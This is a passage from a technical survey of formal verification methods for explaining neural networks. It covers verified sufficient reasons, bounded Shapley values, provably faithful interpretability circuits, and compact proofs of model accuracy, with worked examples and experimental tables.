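A verifier can also save time by working on a smaller network. Bassan and colleagues remove neurons from the original network and compute bounds on each removed neuron's output over the region of the query. They multiply these bounds by the neuron's outgoing weights and add the resulting intervals to the biases of the next layer. The smaller network therefore returns a set of possible outputs for each input, and this set always contains the original network's output.

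The smaller network's output sets contain the original network's outputs. If every output in those sets has the property when some features are fixed and the others vary, then so does every output of the original network, and the fixed features are a sufficient reason for both. A sufficient reason for the original network may not be one for the smaller network, because the sets can also contain outputs that the original never produces. When the method cannot prove the property on the smaller network, it runs the original network on the suspected counterexample. If the counterexample is false, the method restores some neurons and tries again.

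Suppose the method removes the second hidden neuron, ReLU(x + y), from the steering-angle network. The property is again that f is at most 9 near the input (4, 1).

1. The method tests y first, with x fixed at 4. The removed neuron lies in [5, 9], so the smaller network computes ReLU(8 + 3y) minus some number between 5 and 9. Its largest output is 18, at y = 5. The original network returns 14 for (4, 5), which breaks the limit, so y stays in the explanation.
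2. It then tests x, with y fixed at 1. The removed neuron lies in [5, 7], and the smaller network's outputs range from 4 to 10. The largest occurs at x = 6, but the original network returns only 8 for (6, 1), so this is a false counterexample.
3. The method restores the neuron. The range is now 6 to 8, so x is free and the explanation is {y}.

The method settled y without a query about the full network. In larger networks, it starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% whenever it needs more accuracy. Later queries start at the size the previous ones needed, because freeing features makes queries harder.

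Bassan and colleagues compared this method with the deletion algorithm on the full network, using the verifier CORA for both. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional. The radius was 0.01 for MNIST and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table shows average sizes at a deadline.

| Data | Time, full network | Time, smaller networks | Deadline | Pixels, full network | Pixels, smaller networks |
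|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Explaining a traffic-sign image still takes nearly three hours. The method saves time because each query runs faster on a smaller network, taking about 2 seconds with 10% of the traffic-sign network's neurons and 16 seconds with 90%. It does not reduce the number of queries, and each refinement adds another.

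Changing the network's size during the search can matter as much as reducing it. For MNIST, the explanation had 204 pixels at the deadline when the method moved from small to large networks, compared with 507 at a fixed size of 10%, 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. For CIFAR-10, a fixed size of 90% did almost as well as the full method, with 311 pixels compared with 308.

The benefit also depends on the activation function. The MNIST and traffic-sign networks in the table use the sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1. A neuron on a flat part hardly changes within the region, so replacing it with an interval loses little. For ReLU networks on the same data, the method shortened explanations by 14% and 17% at the deadline, compared with 50% and 54% for the sigmoid networks. The ReLU experiments had shorter deadlines, which may explain part of the difference.

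Bassan and colleagues also measured how much of each traffic-sign explanation lay within the sign's outline. The share was 93%, compared with 60% for the sampling tool Anchors. This suggests that the explanations concentrate on the sign, though it does not show that users understand the decision better.

The method guarantees a sufficient explanation at every stage, so a user can stop early and still have a valid one. Bassan and colleagues also prove that the final explanation is minimal and identical to the deletion algorithm's. The proof assumes that the verifier can decide every query about the full network, but their experiments used bounds on the outputs, which may be too loose to do so even when all neurons are present. In practice, these explanations are therefore minimal only relative to the verifier, as FAME's are relative to CROWN.

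### Proving bounds on Shapley values

Verifiers can also make heuristic scores more reliable. Computing SHAP scores exactly for a neural network is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so most tools estimate them by sampling. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a lower and an upper bound between which the exact score provably lies.

Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep their original values and the others take values from a set of background examples. The SHAP score of feature i is

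φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of λ(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the weights λ(S) add up to 1. With n features there are 2^(n−1) such sets. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, VeriSHAP, avoids listing them all by handling many sets as a group. Each group consists of all sets that include certain features and exclude certain others. If a group's definition includes r features and settles s features in total, the weights of its sets add up to

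1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r out of s features.

VeriSHAP bounds the change in v for a whole group by giving each feature a switch that blends its original value with a background value. The switch is 1 for included features, 0 for excluded ones, and any value from 0 to 1 for undecided ones. This turns the group into an ordinary input region, for which a fast variant of CROWN computes bounds. VeriSHAP multiplies each group's bounds by the group's weight and adds up the results. To tighten the bounds, it splits a group into the sets that contain a particular feature and the sets that don't.

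In the steering-angle network, f is x + 2y throughout the region. Fixing x therefore changes the average by −1 whether or not y is fixed, so linear bounds give the exact score without splitting.

Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model needs one split, because a single group can at best limit the first feature's score to between −1/4 and +1/4. After a split on the second feature, each group has weight 1/2, and the exact score is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.

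VeriSHAP thus removes the sampling error from SHAP but does not address Létoffé and colleagues' objection to using averages. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge such criticisms and say they do not aim to defend SHAP's foundations.

The tests of VeriSHAP used small networks for tabular data, 100 background examples and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times. The third and fourth columns show how long VeriSHAP took to determine every score to within ±10% and ±1% of the network's output, respectively.

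| Dataset | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact | Listing all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s | 4 s |
| German credit | 20 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s | 9 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s | out of memory |
| Cars | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s | out of memory |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | – | out of memory |
| Steel annealing | 38 | 269 s | – | – | out of memory |
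| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | – | – | out of memory |

VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to 25 features on these datasets, and useful bounds for some larger ones. It failed to reach even the 10% level on three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features. A bound of plus or minus 10% can also be too wide to rank features. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and its average, so with 60 features many scores may be well below 10% of the output.

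VeriSHAP also took only 34 seconds to find the exact scores for an MNIST image divided into 64 squares, although there are more than 10^19 sets of squares. In this test, missing squares turned black, so removing a square that was already black changed nothing. The bounds showed that the output was the same for very many sets, which made this image much easier than the number of sets would suggest.

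Run time depended less on the size of the network than on the function it computes. Boetius and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden neurons on the mushroom data, and run time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the networks had learned similar decision boundaries, so larger ones needed few additional splits. Replacing ReLU with the curved function tanh had a greater effect, raising the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds.

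Loose bounds widen the range of possible scores, much as they enlarge a sufficient reason. After 400 seconds on the sonar data, plain intervals had narrowed the scores only to within 29% of the output, compared with 1.1% for the CROWN variant. But plain intervals computed exact scores faster on the smaller datasets, because they took less time to process each group.

VeriSHAP keeps its guarantee even when it stops early, because the range still contains the exact score. However, the exact score depends on the chosen background examples. Even an exact SHAP score does not guarantee that the network's decision stays the same when other features change.

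### Networks trained to produce their own explanations

Developers can avoid the search for an explanation by training a network to provide one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a second output that selects a set of features. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time after an attack has altered the features outside the set. The training penalises wrong predictions, changes of label in the second pass and large sets. For MNIST, the explanations contained 1.4% of the pixels, and the label withstood attacks on the other pixels in 99.3% of test cases. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 0.5% and 81%. Producing an explanation took well under a millisecond, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.7 percentage points. These explanations lose the guarantee of sufficiency as well as minimality, because a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample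 exists. A verifier could check the sufficiency of a proposed set with a single query if the network is small enough.

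## Proving that an internal circuit explains the network

A sufficient reason shows which parts of the input guarantee an output, but not how the network computes it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by looking for the internal parts responsible for their behaviour. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, that is thought to produce a given behaviour. Verifiers can check whether it does, but each check requires analysing a network larger than the original.

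### Circuits and patching

To test a circuit, researchers keep its components running and replace the activations of all the others, a step called patching. The replacement can be zero, a component's average activation, or its activation on another input. If the output barely changes, they call the circuit faithful. Automated circuit discovery typically removes components one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the behaviour on a set of sample inputs.

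A circuit that matches the network on sampled inputs may not match it across a whole region. Take the steering-angle network f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Suppose the circuit consists of the first neuron, and we patch the second to 5, its value at the input (4, 1). At that input, the circuit and the network both return 11 − 5 = 6. At (6, 5), the circuit returns 22 but the network returns 16. The gap is x + y − 5, which grows from 0 to 6 across the region.

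Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to rule out such gaps. They call a circuit input-robust if

for every z in the region: | f_C(z) − f(z) | ≤ δ,

where f_C is the circuit with fixed patches and δ is a tolerance. In the example, the circuit is input-robust for δ = 6 but not for δ = 2. If each input may move by at most 0.5 from (4, 1), the gap never exceeds 1, so a tolerance of 1 is enough.

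The choice of patch can also matter. A circuit is patching-robust if, on given inputs, its output stays within δ of the network's when the other components are set to any activations that some input in the region produces. At (4, 1), the first neuron always contributes 11, and the second can take any value from 5 to 11. The patched output therefore ranges from 0 to 6, while the true output is 6.

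### Joining the network to a copy of its circuit

Verifiers normally check properties of one network, but both of these properties compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into one network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, the original network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and the components missing from the copy are replaced with constant values. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ.

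The verifier has to bound this difference directly, as with the margin between two classes. In the example, the network's output ranges from 6 to 16 and the circuit's from 6 to 22. Comparing only these ranges would allow a difference of up to 16, although the true maximum is 6.

For patching robustness, the full network receives a varying input z, while the circuit runs on the fixed input. The full network's activations are used for the components missing from the circuit. Proving both properties at once requires one network to supply patches, another to supply the correct output, and the circuit. Each of these can add unstable ReLUs, so these queries tend to be harder than ordinary ones about the same network.

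### Four grades of minimality

The whole network is always a faithful circuit of itself, so a useful circuit has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with six components whose outputs are combined by XOR. XOR returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two identical components cancel out. The components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

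Together they compute x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also computes x₂ for all four combinations of inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
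| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, …, v₅} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of its components changes the output, so it is also locally minimal. The full set of six components is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₁ changes the output while removing v₆ does not.

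For sufficient reasons, local and subset minimality are the same because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee. Circuits lack this property, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. For example, {v₁} and {v₁, v₂, v₃} are faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. A search that removes one component at a time stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃} and never reaches {v₁}.

The searches differ in cost as well as in what they guarantee:

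- **Binary search** finds a quasi-minimal circuit. It looks for a point in the list of components where removing everything before it preserves the behaviour but removing one more component does not. This takes a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the number of components, or about 7 for 72 components.
- **A single pass**, like the deletion algorithm for features, takes one query per component, or 72. Without monotonicity, it guarantees only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit.
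- **Repeated passes** continue until no single component can go, which makes the result locally minimal. The number of queries can grow with the square of the number of components, up to 2,628 for 72.

If monotonicity holds, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. Neurons that depend on the same inputs will often violate the last condition. In the steering-angle network, for example, the first and second neurons can each be 11, but no input in the region makes both 11 at once.

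Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes the same kind of search as finding a minimum sufficient reason, but it uses blocking sets instead of the features changed by each counterexample. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Even an unfinished search gives a lower bound on circuit size. This method also needs monotonicity.

### What the proofs cost

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to test their method on four small networks. Each circuit had to work for three inputs, which for the classifiers were images of the same class. The sampling-based search checked agreement on those inputs only, while the proved search checked a region around each. Both set the components outside the circuit to zero and made a single pass. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits.

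| Data | Components | Radius | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Proved: time | Proved: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

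All the circuits from the proved search were robust, as the method requires. They were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. (The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although the paper also gives the total as 31.)

The sampled circuits' low robustness shows that agreement on three inputs rarely extends even to small regions around them. It doesn't show how well a search that also tested many altered inputs would have done. A circuit fails the test when the score of the correct class drifts by more than δ, which can happen without the label changing. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the MNIST circuits to preserve half the predicted class's lead over the second-highest class, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Those circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the proved ones.

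On CIFAR-10, the proved search took about 41 seconds per filter tested, with each query limited to 45 seconds of case splitting. At that rate, repeated passes would take 30 hours for one circuit in the worst case.

Larger regions required larger circuits, as they do larger sufficient reasons. When the MNIST radius rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and the search time rose from 10 to 28 minutes. None of the sampled circuits was robust at the larger radius. Although a circuit with 85% of the neurons describes the behaviour correctly, it explains little of it.

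The results for patching robustness were similar.

| Data | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Proved: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| Traffic signs | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits contain 91% of the filters, partly because the tolerance was only 0.1, compared with 2.0 in the input-robustness test. The CIFAR-10 robustness figures also exclude the 31% of cases where the verifier timed out. On MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than the others. Zero and average values may be unlike anything the missing neurons produce near the given images, so a circuit may need extra neurons to compensate.

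The search for cardinally minimal circuits was the slowest. Even with blocking sets of at most three neurons, it needed thousands of queries per MNIST image, which Hadad and colleagues spread over 14 parallel processes. In some runs, the lower bound on circuit size equalled the size of the circuit from the single pass, which proves that this circuit was the smallest possible.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is limited because it depends on verification queries, and verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. They expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

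A different guarantee avoids verifiers altogether. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that circuits can change markedly when researchers replace a few examples with equivalent ones. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this many times. It includes a component only if more than a share τ of the runs select it, excludes it if more than τ reject it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decisions withstand

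r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5.

The method only requires running the discovery algorithm repeatedly, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to GPT-2 Small and to large image classifiers. Its guarantee is statistical and concerns the circuit's stability. A stable circuit can still behave differently from the network on inputs near the examples.

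### The complexity of finding circuits

Faster verifiers would not remove all the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classify many versions of the problem for ordinary feed-forward networks. They call a circuit local if it must match the network on known inputs, and global if it must match on every possible input.

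| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Find a small set of components whose patching produces a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k components never changes the output | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |

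Running a proposed circuit on one input quickly shows whether it is a local solution, so the only difficulty is choosing which components to include. A global circuit must work for every input, so finding one has the same form as finding a minimum sufficient reason. Hadad and colleagues' robust circuits must work for every input in a region, so finding them is a problem of the same form.

Finding a small circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of efficient approximation under standard assumptions. They argue that popular algorithms, which remove one component at a time and run in polynomial time, probably succeed because they find quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can look convincing on a dataset but contain many unnecessary components or fail on other inputs.

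These are worst-case results, so trained networks could still have a structure that makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think existing experiments are evidence against it. They recommend looking for such structure explicitly, because an algorithm could then exploit it with a guarantee.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, using an understanding of a network to prove things about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no ReLUs. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Running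 the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The networks use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

The next proof uses only part of this explanation. Attention produces a weighted average, so the network handles a mixed sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly. For (3, 17, 40, 25), the simpler sequences keep the maximum 40 and the last number 25, with at most one other value, as in (3, 3, 40, 25) and (17, 17, 40, 25). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs avoid checking even these cases by using more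 of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention weights barely depend on the last number.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The guarantees weaken because the proofs assign the most harmful values to components the explanation leaves out, whereas ordinary patching assigns them typical values.

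The last two rows show how a better argument can recover some of the loss with the same amount of computation. Suppose a proof needs a lower bound on −10y + (10y + z), where y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives −10, because it allows y to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. This dependency problem also makes interval bounds loose. Moving the second term's average over z, which is 10y + 0.5, into the first term cancels y and gives the exact minimum, 0.

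Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

### Where the explanation runs out

The approach failed when small errors accumulated. The network's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" accounts for nearly all of that product and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so approximating the product itself by this one pattern works well. But multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately. Each matrix's error was small, but to prove a bound they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude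 larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise". They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case more interpretability research would not help. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would not be proofs in the sense used here.

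Later work has tested the idea on other small networks. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier explanations of networks that add numbers on a clock face (modular addition) treated the ReLU layer as a black box and checked it by trying every input. The study found that the ReLUs approximate an integral, and used this to bound the layer's error without trying every input.

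In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network. Because this network is symmetric, running it once establishes its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever this difference is smaller than the ideal network's margin, the real network must also be right.

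The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and the advantage grows with the number of possible rearrangements. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half did not follow the proposed algorithm, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in the explanation.

A rival explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Earlier researchers had supported it by intervening on the networks' activations, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that it could not correctly explain. A tight proof is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than the results of such interventions. Failed proofs count less strongly against an explanation, because their worst-case assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

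### Whether understanding lowers the cost of verification

In these experiments, understanding the network reduced the compute needed for proofs. The verifier uses the explanation as a hint and checks how far the real network departs from it, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound but never a false one. Researchers can therefore find explanations by any method, including unreliable ones.

The savings are weaker evidence about verifiers in general, because both comparisons are with trying every input rather than with a modern verifier that uses bounds and case splitting. Trying every input is possible here only because there are finitely many, unlike in a continuous region of images. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so they do not show which features or components suffice for a single decision.

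The operation counts also don't include the work of finding the explanation and turning it into a proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this work as the main bottleneck for larger models, since researchers have so far written the proofs by hand. It proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a model trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. But a crosscoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and a proof has to account for the error. In the paper's tests, the reconstruction was less accurate in deeper layers.

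Understanding a network can replace part of a search when the network follows a simple algorithm closely enough that the remaining error stays below the network's margin. This does not work for every network, because a true property may have no short proof.
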